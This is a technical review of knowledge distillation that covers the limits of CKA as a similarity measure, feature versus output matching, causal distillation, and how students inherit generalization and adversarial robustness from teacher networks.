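$$S^\top T=S^\top S=n\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^\top T=n\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

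$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}\approx 0.99995$$

The student's activations are the same whether $b$ is +1 or −1, so any method of predicting $b$ from them is right half the time.

The feature $b$ makes up one part in 101 of the teacher's variance. CKA squares these shares, so $b$ contributes only one part in 10,001 to the squared size of the teacher's Gram matrix. The score weights features by their variance and does not depend on which of them the teacher's decision uses. Other students of the same teacher show how far apart the two can be:

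| Student's activations | CKA with the teacher | Best linear reader of $b$ | Best reader of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10a,\,0)$ | 0.99995 | 50% | 50% |
| $(10a,\,0.1b)$ | 0.99995 | 100% | 100% |
| $(a,\,10b)$ | 0.02 | 100% | 100% |
| $2a+b$ (one unit) | 0.80 | 75% | 100% |

The student in the second row still contains $b$ at a very small scale, and a readout can amplify it. Its CKA with the teacher differs from that of the student without $b$ only in the sixth decimal place. The student $(a, 10b)$ has a CKA of almost zero, although a linear readout can compute the same things from this student as from the teacher.

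The Procrustes distance is more sensitive to the loss of $b$. Its squared value for $(10a, 0)$ is about 1% of the teacher's variance, which is about 200 times the 0.00005 drop in CKA but still small. Rescaling every teacher unit to the same variance before computing CKA would lower the score to 0.71, but it would also give equal weight to a unit that carried only noise.

Ordinary students usually also train on labels or teacher outputs, and these additional losses push them to keep any feature the current task needs. A feature that only a later task will use is more likely to be lost, because the matching loss may be the only one pushing the student to keep it.

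Two networks can get a perfect similarity score while detecting different features, if those features always occur together in the matching data. Suppose the teacher detects cows, the student detects grass, and every cow in the matching data stands on grass while no other picture contains any. The two networks could then have identical activations and a CKA of exactly 1, but their activations would differ on a picture of a cow on a beach. *Obstacles to Inferring Mechanistic Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) showed that confounds of this kind can produce high similarity between systems that rely on different features. Neuroscientists widely use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the pairwise similarities or distances among inputs in two systems, much as CKA does.

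### What a lossless match guarantees

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. The student that lost $b$ looks like a counterexample, but their definitions exclude it. They call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither adds any information about $Y$ once the other is known:

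$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0$$

Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input $X$ in place of $Y$. "Similar" here means exactly equivalent in information. The teacher's activations hold two bits about the input and the student's hold one, so they fail the condition regardless of their CKA.

Representational similarity implies functional similarity because an answer computed from the input $X$ contains no information that $X$ lacks. If neither representation adds information about $X$ to what the other provides, neither can add information about that answer. Functional similarity does not imply representational similarity, because a task may need only part of the input. For example, if the task is to report $a$, then $(10a, b)$ and $(10a, 0)$ are functionally similar but not representationally similar.

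These definitions put no limit on how a representation is decoded, so the single unit $2a+b$ counts as a perfect copy of the teacher. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restate them using usable information, a measure that Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2020. It depends on a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. Let $L_Z$ be the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor in the family achieves when predicting $Y$ from $Z$, and $L_0$ the lowest that any achieves without $Z$. The usable information about $Y$ in $Z$ is $L_0-L_Z$.

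For linear predictors, $2a+b$ contains less usable information about $b$ than the teacher's activations do.

The sufficiency result still holds after this change if the family contains maps that turn each representation into the other without loss, and if composing two of its members gives another member. Suppose $Z_2=\psi(Z_1)$ and $h_2$ is a head for $Z_2$. Then $h_2(\psi(Z_1))=h_2(Z_2)$ on every input, so $h_2$ with $\psi$ in front of it serves as a head for $Z_1$. The theorem is therefore about what a suitably fitted head could compute from a representation, not what the network computes with its existing head. By this standard, a rotated copy of the teacher's features is functionally similar to the original, even if the old head fails on it.

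Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory with graded measures of representational and functional similarity. They measured representational similarity as the share of variance in one representation that the best permitted map can predict from the other. They measured functional similarity by stitching, in which a trained map feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. The stitching score is the combined network's accuracy divided by the second network's own accuracy. For both measures, they computed the value in each direction and took the lower one.

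One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks, using three families of maps: all affine maps (linear maps plus a shift), rotations with an overall scale, and rotations alone. With each family, as representational similarity approached 1, the proportion of pairs with a functional similarity score above 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity passed the same threshold. Functional similarity was higher on a less detailed task, when the CIFAR-100 networks had new heads for 20 broad groups instead of the original 100 classes, with rare exceptions among pairs that were already close to the maximum.

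The theorem applies only to a lossless match, so it does not cover the student that lost $b$. With affine maps, that student's representational similarity to the teacher is 0.99, but its functional score on the sign of $b$ is 0.5. Such cases may have been rare in the experiment because both networks in each pair were trained on labels from the same dataset, which encourages both to represent the classes prominently. A student trained on a matching loss alone has no labels to encourage this. The experiment also did not include transformers.

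Stitching often worked in only one direction. The lost-feature example has the same asymmetry, since a map can remove $b$ from the teacher's activations but cannot restore it to the student's. For distillation, the informative direction is stitching the student's activations into the teacher's later layers, because this tests whether the student has kept what those layers use.

### One function, many geometries

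Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, start from the other side: they fix what a network computes and ask which hidden representations it can have. Their networks have two linear layers, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, with hidden activations $h=W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1$$

so the same function can have hidden activations $Qh$. Han's argument used the special case in which $Q$ is a rotation, which leaves CKA unchanged. A general $Q$ also stretches the activations, and so changes which inputs look alike. The hidden layer can also carry features that the output weights ignore. Braun and colleagues derived equations for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error, and found that they permit almost any hidden geometry. In one illustration, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy while the items' hidden activations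 formed the shape of an elephant.

Two networks can also have matching representations but compute different functions. For example, suppose both have the activations $(10a, b)$, but one reads them with the weights $(0, 1)$ and outputs $b$, while the other uses $(1, 0)$ and outputs $10a$. Their CKA is exactly 1, but the signs of their outputs agree on only half the inputs.

Penalizing large activations and weights makes the geometry unique. Suppose a network must output $\beta b$, with $\beta$ positive, and one hidden unit has activation $cb$. The output weight must then be $\beta/c$, and the sum of squares $c^2+\beta^2/c^2$ is smallest when $c^2=\beta$. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that if a solution minimizes the total squared size of the hidden activations and the output weights, the task completely determines the similarities between the hidden activations for different inputs.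 The activations can then differ only by a rotation or reflection. Minimizing the size of both weight matrices also gives a unique geometry, but a different one unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

In such a network, the variance of a feature reflects how much the network uses it. The teacher in the lost-feature example could not be a minimal network for $b$, because almost all its activity represents a feature that doesn't affect its decision. By the formula above, $(10a, b)$ would be the minimal representation for a network with outputs $100a$ and $b$. Removing $b$ would reduce the squared size of that network's output by only one part in 10,001. CKA is a much better guide to function under these conditions, although any decision that depends on the sign of $b$ would still be lost.

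Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards a minimal solution, because the error such noise is expected to add grows with exactly the quantities that the minimal solution keeps small. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect. Neither does low error on new data, since solutions with arbitrary hidden geometries can generalize equally well. At least in linear networks, then, a student's test accuracy does not constrain the geometry of its hidden layer.

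The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 digits looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same class as before. They also rescaled hidden units, duplicated them or added unused ones without changing the network's function. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights. Producing the elephants took a special optimization, so the result shows that such solutions exist, not that ordinary training finds them. Training from small initial weights had produced a representation that reflected the digit classes.

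The two theories are compatible because Almudévar and Ortega let the reader adapt, while Braun and colleagues count it as part of the function. Braun and colleagues change the function while keeping the representation by changing the reader, so a newly fitted reader could recover either function. They also change the representation while keeping the function, which gives further examples of networks that are functionally but not representationally similar. Together, the theories imply that a matched representation determines a student's outputs on the matching data only if the match preserves every feature the teacher's reader uses, and the student's reader fits the student's coordinates and computes the same function of those features as the teacher's.

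### Why the two 2026 experiments disagree

Han found that matching outputs, not matching features, determined what the student network did. Yang and Park found that matching features passed on an ability to generalize that matching outputs did not. Their experiments differ in nearly all the ways that should matter according to the theories.

| | Han, CKA loss alone | Han, projector loss alone | Yang and Park, main experiment |
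|---|---|---|---|
| What the loss matches | Similarities between inputs, at the last token of each passage | Activations, after a learned projector | Activations in the teacher's own coordinates |
| Other training | None | None | Ordinary pretraining, then labels for the new task |
| Reader | Not fitted to the matched features | Output head receives no gradient | Trains together with the rest of the network |
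| Outcome | Present next-token predictions | Present next-token predictions | Accuracy on new combinations after fine-tuning |

The later layers in Han's experiments had not been trained to use the matched activations, which is enough to explain why the feature losses failed. Yang and Park avoided this problem in two ways, since their loss fixed the coordinates of the activations and the later layers learned to use those activations while training on labels.

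Han's theory allows for this. According to Han, a feature loss can contribute to what a model does if training also fits the reader or fixes the coordinates the reader depends on. Han rejects feature matching only as a substitute for an output loss. Yang and Park never used it that way, since their students always had another training signal.

Output distillation had opposite results because the studies measured different outcomes. Han's output loss directly targeted the measured outcome, while Yang and Park's covered only the old tasks. As the deep linear networks show, two networks can produce the same outputs now but arrange their hidden features differently, and that arrangement can affect what they learn next.

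In the larger Pythia experiment, a teacher's own behaviour was a poor guide to how much it could help a student. Yang and Park chose the two teachers for their scores under regularized fine-tuning, 0.48 and 0.47. After plain fine-tuning, the first scored only 0.30, below one student's 0.37. Matching either teacher's deep layers raised that student's score to about 0.5. The student can't have gained by copying the first teacher's answers after plain fine-tuning, because it already scored higher. This fits the idea that the loss passed on a good starting point for learning.

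It is less clear whether using an output loss alongside the feature loss makes a difference. Han combined the two, including with a damaged student and a wider teacher. A weak feature term gave the same results as output distillation alone but took about twice as long, while a stronger one made training unstable and caused it to diverge on some seeds. But Han evaluated those students only on their predictions and generated text, not on learning a new task, so the experiments could not have shown the kind of benefit that Yang and Park found.

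### A crossed experiment

Since the two experiments differ in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters. A single experiment could vary the differences separately, using the transformers from the city experiment, which are small enough to train by the hundreds. It would start with a teacher that generalizes well and copies of a student that does not. Each copy would learn to match one of five targets: the teacher's activations, a rotated version of those activations, the teacher's similarity structure (through CKA), the teacher's outputs, or, as a control, the teacher's activations shuffled among inputs. For each target, one copy would train on the matching loss alone and another would add the ordinary next-token loss. All copies would train on the same text for the same number of steps, matching their target at every token.

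One would then test each student with its existing reader, and test it again after freezing the matched layers and training the later ones on the old tasks. Separate copies would learn the new task under one fixed procedure, once with the matching loss still on and once without it. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The old reader cannot use the new coordinates | Students with the CKA or rotated target fail at first and recover when the later layers retrain |
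| CKA has let small features disappear | Students with the CKA target still fail after retraining, while those with the rotated target recover |
| Feature matching needs another training signal | Adding the next-token loss removes most of the failures without separate retraining |
| Present outputs and later learning depend on different properties | Output distillation gives the closest agreement now, and feature matching gives the best accuracy on the new task |

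Several of these could be true together. Training students to match the rotated target would also test whether Yang and Park's result depends partly on the match between individual units. If it does, those students would learn the new task less well than students trained to match the original activations.

Retraining needs its own baseline because, with enough examples, the later layers might learn the old tasks from almost any features, including those of the control students. Every student should therefore get the same small set of examples, and only an advantage over students trained on the shuffled target counts as evidence of inheritance.

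### Matching the causal role of activations

The losses so far compare activations or outputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, added a loss that compares what happens to the output when someone changes the activations. Their method uses interchange interventions. One runs a network on a base input $x$, replaces some of its hidden activations with the values they take on a source input $x'$, and lets the later layers finish the computation. The student must respond to the replacement as the teacher does. In simplified form, the loss is

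$$L_{\text{int}}=\sum_{x,x'}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_T(x;\,A_T\leftarrow x')\;\|\;f_S(x;\,A_S\leftarrow x')\bigr)$$

where $A_T$ is a chosen set of units in the teacher, $A_S$ is the corresponding set in the student, and the arrow marks the replacement.

In the lost-feature example, let the base input have $b=+1$ and the source input $b=-1$. Replacing the teacher's second unit with its value on the source input changes it from +1 to −1 and reverses the teacher's decision. The student's second unit is zero on both inputs, so the same replacement leaves the student's decision unchanged. The loss is therefore large, even though CKA is 0.99995. Replacing the first unit doesn't change the teacher's decision, so the loss penalizes a student whose decision changes with $a$. The loss thus weights a feature by its effect on the output, even if the feature's variance is small.

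This condition is stricter than matching the representation and the outputs separately. Consider a student with three units, $(10a, b, b)$, whose reader uses only the third. Its decisions are identical to the teacher's and its CKA with the teacher is again 0.99995, so it would do almost perfectly on a combination of output distillation and a CKA loss. But if the student's second unit is matched to the teacher's second unit, replacing the value of that unit in both networks reverses the teacher's decision and leaves the student's unchanged, because the student's reader takes $b$ from the third unit instead.

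When $x'=x$, the interchange changes no activations, so ordinary output distillation is a special case of the interchange loss. The loss also reduces to output distillation when the interchange replaces a whole layer through which all the information passes, because the network then produces its output for $x'$. The constraint beyond output distillation comes from replacing only part of the computation, such as a few units or the activations at one token.

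Researchers must therefore choose which parts of the student correspond to which parts of the teacher. If they match individual units, a student that performs the same computation as the teacher in rotated coordinates could fail the test, just as it fails a direct comparison of activations. Replacing activations can also create combinations that no real input produces, and the student's response to those may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

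Wu and colleagues distilled BERT into smaller models and reported that the additional loss improved language modelling and several language-understanding benchmarks over standard distillation. These gains suggest that the loss is useful, but benchmark scores do not measure whether the student uses its features as the teacher does. Replacements on held-out inputs would test that directly. Like the other losses, this one constrains the student only on the inputs and replacements seen in training, so the student could still respond differently from the teacher on other inputs.

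## What students inherit on shifted and adversarial inputs

Every loss described so far constrains the student only on the matching data. When the matching text left out a domain, Han's repaired language models agreed with their teachers on only about a tenth of tokens in that domain. Students do better on variations of the matching data, though some of what they gain does not come from the teacher.

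### Students with a different architecture

Some networks generalize well because of their architecture. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in a picture, so it can recognize a digit wherever it appears. Treating all positions alike is an inductive bias, meaning a preference that a learning algorithm has before it sees any data. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) lacks this bias because it has separate weights for every pixel, so it has to learn each position separately. In *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) asked whether a student can acquire the effects of a bias that its own architecture lacks.

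They trained both kinds of network on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on digits of a different size or in a different position. The distilled students trained only on the teacher's outputs for ordinary digits, at a temperature of 5. Test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Student | Teacher | Ordinary digits | Rescaled | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| MLP | None | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
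| MLP | MLP | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| MLP | Convolutional | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| Convolutional | MLP | 99.0 | 95.5 | 97.6 |

With a convolutional teacher, the MLP student closed about 65% of the gap on rescaled digits and 23% on moved ones, although it never trained on either. With an MLP teacher, which serves as a control because it has no useful bias to pass on, the student closed 27% of the gap on rescaled digits and 4% on moved ones. A good part of the gain on rescaled digits therefore came from distillation itself, while most of the smaller gain on moved digits seems to come from the convolutional teacher.

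A student's behaviour on new inputs depends on its own architecture as well as on its teacher. In the last row of the table, a convolutional student that learned from an MLP recognized 97.6% of the moved digits, compared with about 37% for MLPs trained alone. The student had learned its teacher's answers on ordinary digits but generalized differently to moved ones.

Abnar and colleagues found the same dependence in language. The task was to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, which is hard when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". The teacher was an LSTM, a network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size. Its accuracy was 97.7%. A standard transformer, which can use all the words at once, reached 95.4% on its own and 96.0% when distilled from the LSTM, closing about a quarter of the gap. A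 transformer that could use only earlier words closed about three-fifths of its gap, and one that also applied the same layer repeatedly, as an LSTM does, closed almost three-quarters. Distilling each transformer from another of its own kind changed little. Because the test sentences came from the same source as the training sentences, this experiment concerns difficult inputs more than shifted ones.

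All of this transfer used the teachers' outputs, but the students' representations changed too. Abnar and colleagues use two-dimensional maps of the networks to show that, after distillation from an LSTM or a convolutional network, the pattern of similarities among a student's penultimate activations moved closer to the teacher's. This change could have caused the better generalization or merely accompanied it.

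### New styles and misleading cues

If the arrangement of a teacher's features explains how it generalizes, then adding a feature loss to output distillation ought to help most on shifted data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftKD*, made that comparison for 15 methods. They used two measures of shift from earlier work. Let $v$ be a property of an image that does not determine its label, such as style or colour, with density $\phi(v)$ in training and $\psi(v)$ at test. Then

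$$F_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{V_1}|\phi(v)-\psi(v)|\,dv,\qquad F_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{V_2}\sqrt{\phi(v)\psi(v)}\,\sum_y|\phi(y\mid v)-\psi(y\mid v)|\,dv$$

where $V_1$ contains the values of $v$ that occur in only one of the two datasets and $V_2$ those that occur in both. Diversity shift, $F_{\text{div}}$, is large when the test images have styles that never appeared in training. Correlation shift, $F_{\text{cor}}$, is large when a familiar property now goes with different labels. Suppose half of all digits are red and half green, and colour goes with the label on 90% of training digits but only 10% of test digits. Both colours occur in both datasets, so diversity shift is zero, while correlation shift is $\tfrac12\times2\times0.5\times1.6=0.8$.

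Three of their datasets (PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet) have diversity shift, with styles such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The other two have correlation shift. In CelebA-Blond, blond hair correlates with gender in training but not at test, and in ColorMNIST, the correlation between colour and digit class reverses at test. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18. In Zhang and colleagues' general form of the loss, each method adds its own term to a label loss and an output loss. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the losses described in earlier sections.

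| Training of the student | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 76.0 | 63.5 | 34.4 | 83.9 | 11.0 |
| Output distillation | 81.1 | 65.4 | 37.5 | 84.6 | 12.9 |
| FitNets | 73.2 | 60.5 | 23.9 | 85.8 | 11.7 |
| Attention transfer | 80.7 | 65.5 | 37.4 | 84.6 | 10.7 |
| Relational (distances and angles) | 76.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 84.4 | 10.2 |
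| Similarity-preserving | 81.6 | 65.2 | 34.7 | 84.6 | 11.1 |
| Contrastive | 79.7 | 63.9 | 37.8 | 83.6 | 11.5 |
| *Teacher* | *82.6* | *70.7* | *38.8* | *84.7* | *11.9* |

Output distillation averaged 56.3% over the five datasets, and none of the 15 methods averaged higher. Two tied with it, one that compares similarities between inputs and one that matches logits, although Zhang and colleagues group the latter with the relational methods. FitNets and the distance-and-angle loss averaged 51.0% and 50.4%, below the 53.8% of a student trained without a teacher. FitNets scored best on CelebA-Blond, but by less than the variation between its own runs.

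These rankings are evidence against feature losses having a general advantage on shifted data. They do not show that any particular loss is useless, because Zhang and colleagues usually took the loss weights from the original papers, where they had been tuned for other datasets. The researchers also warn that their negative claims apply only to the settings they tested.

The choice of layer made a large difference. On PACS, output distillation scored 81.1%. Adding a loss on the first, second or third of four layers reduced this to 75.7%, 71.7% and 72.3%, while a loss on the last layer raised it to 82.1%. The last-layer loss helped most on sketches, where the score rose from 69.4% to 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-level features mislead students under shift because they carry information about style and context. This is consistent with experiments by Ojha and colleagues, in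 which middle-layer matching failed to pass on colour invariance. Another possible explanation for the lower scores is that a strong loss on an early layer damaged features that were already useful. The students started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and without that pretraining the score fell to 38.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that students take on their teachers' biases, but in their ColorMNIST experiment the bias was in the data that all the networks shared. Every network relied on colour and so scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. A teacher trained with invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a network for using cues whose relation to the label varies between training environments, scored 26.6%, against 23.8% for an ordinary teacher. Their students scored 11.4% and 10.3%, respectively, so neither acquired its teacher's modest resistance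 to the bias. A student without a teacher scored 10.2%, so it had learned to rely on colour from the labels alone.

### Recognizing unknown traffic

A classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes, and it should be less confident about them. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) studied this in networks that identify web services from encrypted traffic. The networks were trained on 102 services. At test time, they also received traffic from 19 others, recorded up to 35 weeks after training. Abbasi measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known sample gets a higher "known" score than a randomly chosen unknown one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

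This experiment has an unusually good control for inheritance because it compares each student with another student's teacher as well as its own. Abbasi trained several teachers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, then distilled two of them into identical small students at a temperature of 4. For every sample, each network produced an energy score, a measure of familiarity computed from its logits. Each student's scores correlated more with its own teacher's than with the other teacher's. The difference was about 0.02 after Abbasi subtracted the difference for an undistilled student. A student trained only on a teacher's top prediction for each sample, without the probabilities, showed no such difference. The distilled students had therefore inherited something specific to their own teacher, and the effect held for unknown services as well as known ones. However,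 it was small and didn't make the students better at detection by energy score.

The teacher's real advantage was in its representation. By energy score, an ensemble of five large networks detected unknown traffic no better than the undistilled student. Abbasi then used a detector that reads the penultimate activations. For an activation vector $h$, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

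$$d^2(h)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean activation for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes. By this measure the ensemble was better by 0.073. Comparing distances between layers of different widths is only approximate, but comparisons among the students, which all had the same architecture, avoid that problem.

Abbasi tried to pass on an advantage in the teacher's representation by matching that representation, using the similarity-preserving loss of Tung and Mori and one member of the ensemble as the teacher. The student gained 0.014 over an undistilled one, with a confidence interval that included zero. Output distillation from the same teacher gained 0.078 on the same test weeks. The feature loss did affect training, since it raised the student's final training loss, but the student classified known services as accurately as before.

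Abbasi's geometric explanation is that the similarity-preserving loss lets the student rotate and rescale its features, while the detector depends on the absolute positions of the classes. But Abbasi fits the detector to each network's own features, so if the student rotates its activations, the class means and covariance rotate with them and every distance stays the same. Uniform rescaling also cancels, apart from any effect of the regularization Abbasi applied to the covariance. A more likely geometric cause is that, as in the lost-feature example, the student may have lost low-variance directions that barely affect the similarities. The detector divides by the variance, so it gives them the same weight as the others.

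The failure may also have a simpler cause, such as the loss weight, which Abbasi set to 100 and never tuned. Abbasi also trained these students at only one of the study's three starting dates and added the experiment after seeing the main results. Abbasi explicitly declines to conclude that feature distillation can't transfer this ability.

Output distillation may not have transferred it either. Label smoothing, which uses no teacher, improved the same detector by 0.011 more than output distillation. At a temperature of 1, where the teacher's probabilities were almost as hard as labels, distillation gave no improvement. Both results suggest that soft targets produced the better representation, whether or not they came from a teacher.

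The same control casts doubt on one of Abbasi's examples of inherited weakness. Distillation at a temperature of 4 made the student worse at detecting unknown services similar to the known ones, lowering its energy-score AUROC from 0.846 to 0.788, close to its teacher's 0.805. But label smoothing, which uses no teacher, lowered it to 0.795. A separate experiment gives better evidence that a student can inherit a fault. Abbasi gave the teacher an artificial feature that predicted the label, and hid that feature from the student. The student still became more overconfident than one whose teacher had never had the feature.

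### Matching values and matching changes

Adversarial attacks test a student on inputs close to the matching data, since the attacker may change each pixel only by a small amount, called the radius of the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. A student that matches a robust teacher on an image may still behave differently from that teacher on an almost identical one, because matching a function's value at a point does not limit how fast the function changes there.

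Take a teacher with a single input $x$ and output $x$, which classifies by the sign of the output. The matching data are the two points $-1$ and $1$. Both of the following students agree with the teacher exactly at both points:

| Function | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Output at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Student A: $x-2\sin \pi x$ | 1 | 7.3 | −0.38 |
| Student B: $x-4\sin^2 \pi x$ | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

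Moving the input from 1 to 0.8 leaves the teacher's decision unchanged but reverses both students' decisions. A loss that also compared slopes would penalize student A but not student B, whose slope is correct at the matching point and then changes quickly. To penalize student B, the loss must compare outputs at other points in the neighbourhood. Matching hidden activations on the original images, like matching outputs on them, does not ensure that the student agrees with the teacher on nearby inputs.

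Students sometimes acquire robustness even when they are distilled only on unaltered images. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained students to match their teachers' outputs on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with no label loss. Some students became robust and others did not. The teacher's robust accuracy was the main difference, though not the only one, between the successes and some of the failures.

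| Teacher | Student | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 56.6% | 21.7% |

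Adversarial training means training on attacked images with their correct labels, and TRADES is a variant that also trains the model to give similar outputs on the original and attacked images. A robust ResNet-18 teacher passed on most of its robustness, while the wide teachers were more robust but passed on much less. On CIFAR-100, a wide teacher with 28.4% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.3%, and giving the true labels 5% of the weight in the loss reduced the student's robust accuracy to 0.02%.

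In the worst CIFAR-10 case, the student classified 92.5% of ordinary test images correctly and its teacher only 84.4%, so the student had not copied its teacher's function. A likely reason is that the wide teacher fitted its training images so closely that its outputs on them differed little from the labels, though Goldblum and colleagues did not test this.

Their remedy was to make the student match the teacher in the neighbourhood of each image. At every step, they searched for the perturbation $\delta$ that did most harm to the student, then minimized

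$$L_{\text{ARD}}=\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{\text{student}}(x+\delta),\;p^{\text{teacher}}(x)\bigr)$$

The student is trained to give the teacher's answer for the original image even when its own input has been changed. With the ResNet-18 teacher, this training raised the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's own. The student therefore did not inherit all of its robustness from the teacher. Some came from training on attacked images, which would also improve robustness with other training targets. Goldblum and colleagues report that their students were also more robust than networks of the same design trained adversarially on labels, so the teacher's outputs contributed too.

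### Input gradients and a conditional guarantee

Searching for perturbations at every step is slow. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, matched slopes instead. They added to output distillation a penalty on the distance between input gradients, which describe how each network's label loss changes as each pixel changes:

$$\bigl\|\nabla_x L_{\text{label}}(f_S(x),y)-\nabla_x L_{\text{label}}(f_T(x),y)\bigr\|_2$$

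They state a guarantee for this method. Suppose the teacher's decision is constant within a certain radius of every data point, the student reaches zero loss, and both networks are linear within that radius. If $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the gradients of the logits, then

$$f_S(x+\epsilon)=f_S(x)+\epsilon^\top g_S(x)=f_T(x)+\epsilon^\top g_T(x)=f_T(x+\epsilon)$$

so the student's decision is constant within the same radius. This is certified robustness, meaning that it covers every possible attack within the radius and not just the ones someone has tried.

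The assumptions are strong, and the weakest step is the one from zero loss to equal gradients. The penalty compares gradients of the label loss, which combine the gradients of all the logits. Matching that combination is enough to fix the decision when there are two classes, but with ten the individual gradients can still differ. A label loss of exactly zero would also make both gradients in the penalty zero, leaving nothing to match. The result explains why gradient matching should help, but it does not certify any trained student.

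Their second result needs neither a perfect student nor linear networks. For any perturbation within the radius $\delta$, the difference between the student's and the teacher's label losses is at most

$$\gamma_S+\gamma_T+L_{\text{label}}(f_S(x),y)+L_{\text{label}}(f_T(x),y)+\delta\,\|\nabla_S-\nabla_T\|$$

where $\nabla_S$ and $\nabla_T$ are the two input gradients, and $\gamma$ is the largest error one makes within the radius by treating that network's loss as linear. The bound covers both of the invented students. Student A has a large gradient difference, and student B has a large $\gamma_S$.

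Shao and colleagues measured these quantities for MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10. The teacher was a wide network trained with TRADES. Accuracies are in percent, and the radii are fractions of the full range of pixel values.

| Training of the student | No attack | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Gradient difference | $\gamma_S$ at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.10 | 12.4 |
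| Output distillation | 92.6 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 1.96 | 6.0 |
| With gradient matching | 93.0 | 30.2 | 17.8 | 0.59 | 2.6 |
| Goldblum and colleagues' method | 91.7 | 49.5 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| Both | 92.2 | 53.5 | 25.9 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| *Teacher* | *84.9* | *72.3* | *56.7* | | |

Gradient matching and the method of Goldblum and colleagues brought the students' gradients equally close to the teacher's. But the student that trained on attacked images had a much more nearly linear loss, and at the smaller radius it was also much more robust. Student B illustrates this difference. Even the best student was far less robust than the teacher. This may be partly because half the weight in these losses went to the labels. Shao and colleagues found that the earlier method gave more robust but less accurate students without the labels.

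On ImageNet, gradient matching with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5% at a radius of 0.003, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 66.3% to 54.2%. Attempts to train with the earlier method on ImageNet did not converge. Gradient matching also worked when the student had a different architecture. A pretrained vision transformer's robust accuracy rose from 24.6% to 50.4% when it learned from the same ResNet-50, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

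Some of the improvement was not inherited from the teacher. In one case, a strong set of attacks reduced a vision transformer teacher to 0.4% accuracy at a radius of 0.001, yet its ResNet-18 student kept 50.0%. Since the teacher had almost no robustness to pass on under those attacks, the penalty probably helped by smoothing the student's loss, as it would with many other targets. Shuffling the teacher's gradients among images, or replacing them with zeros, would measure that general effect. Any claim that brain recordings make a network more robust needs a similar control.

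Robustness is also harder to inherit than vulnerability. Ojha and colleagues found that images built to fool a teacher often also fooled its student. For that to happen, the two networks need to share only one direction in which a small change causes an error. A student is robust only if no small change causes an error, including changes that would not fool its teacher.

### Why stronger robust teachers can fail

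When a student is trained to match its teacher on attacked images, a better teacher does not always give a better student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace some of the failures to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and collected the training images that all 60 got wrong at their most robust stage. Of the 50,000 training images, they found 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large wide ResNet. Larger networks can learn many of the images that smaller ones cannot, so the images are not simply mislabelled or corrupted.

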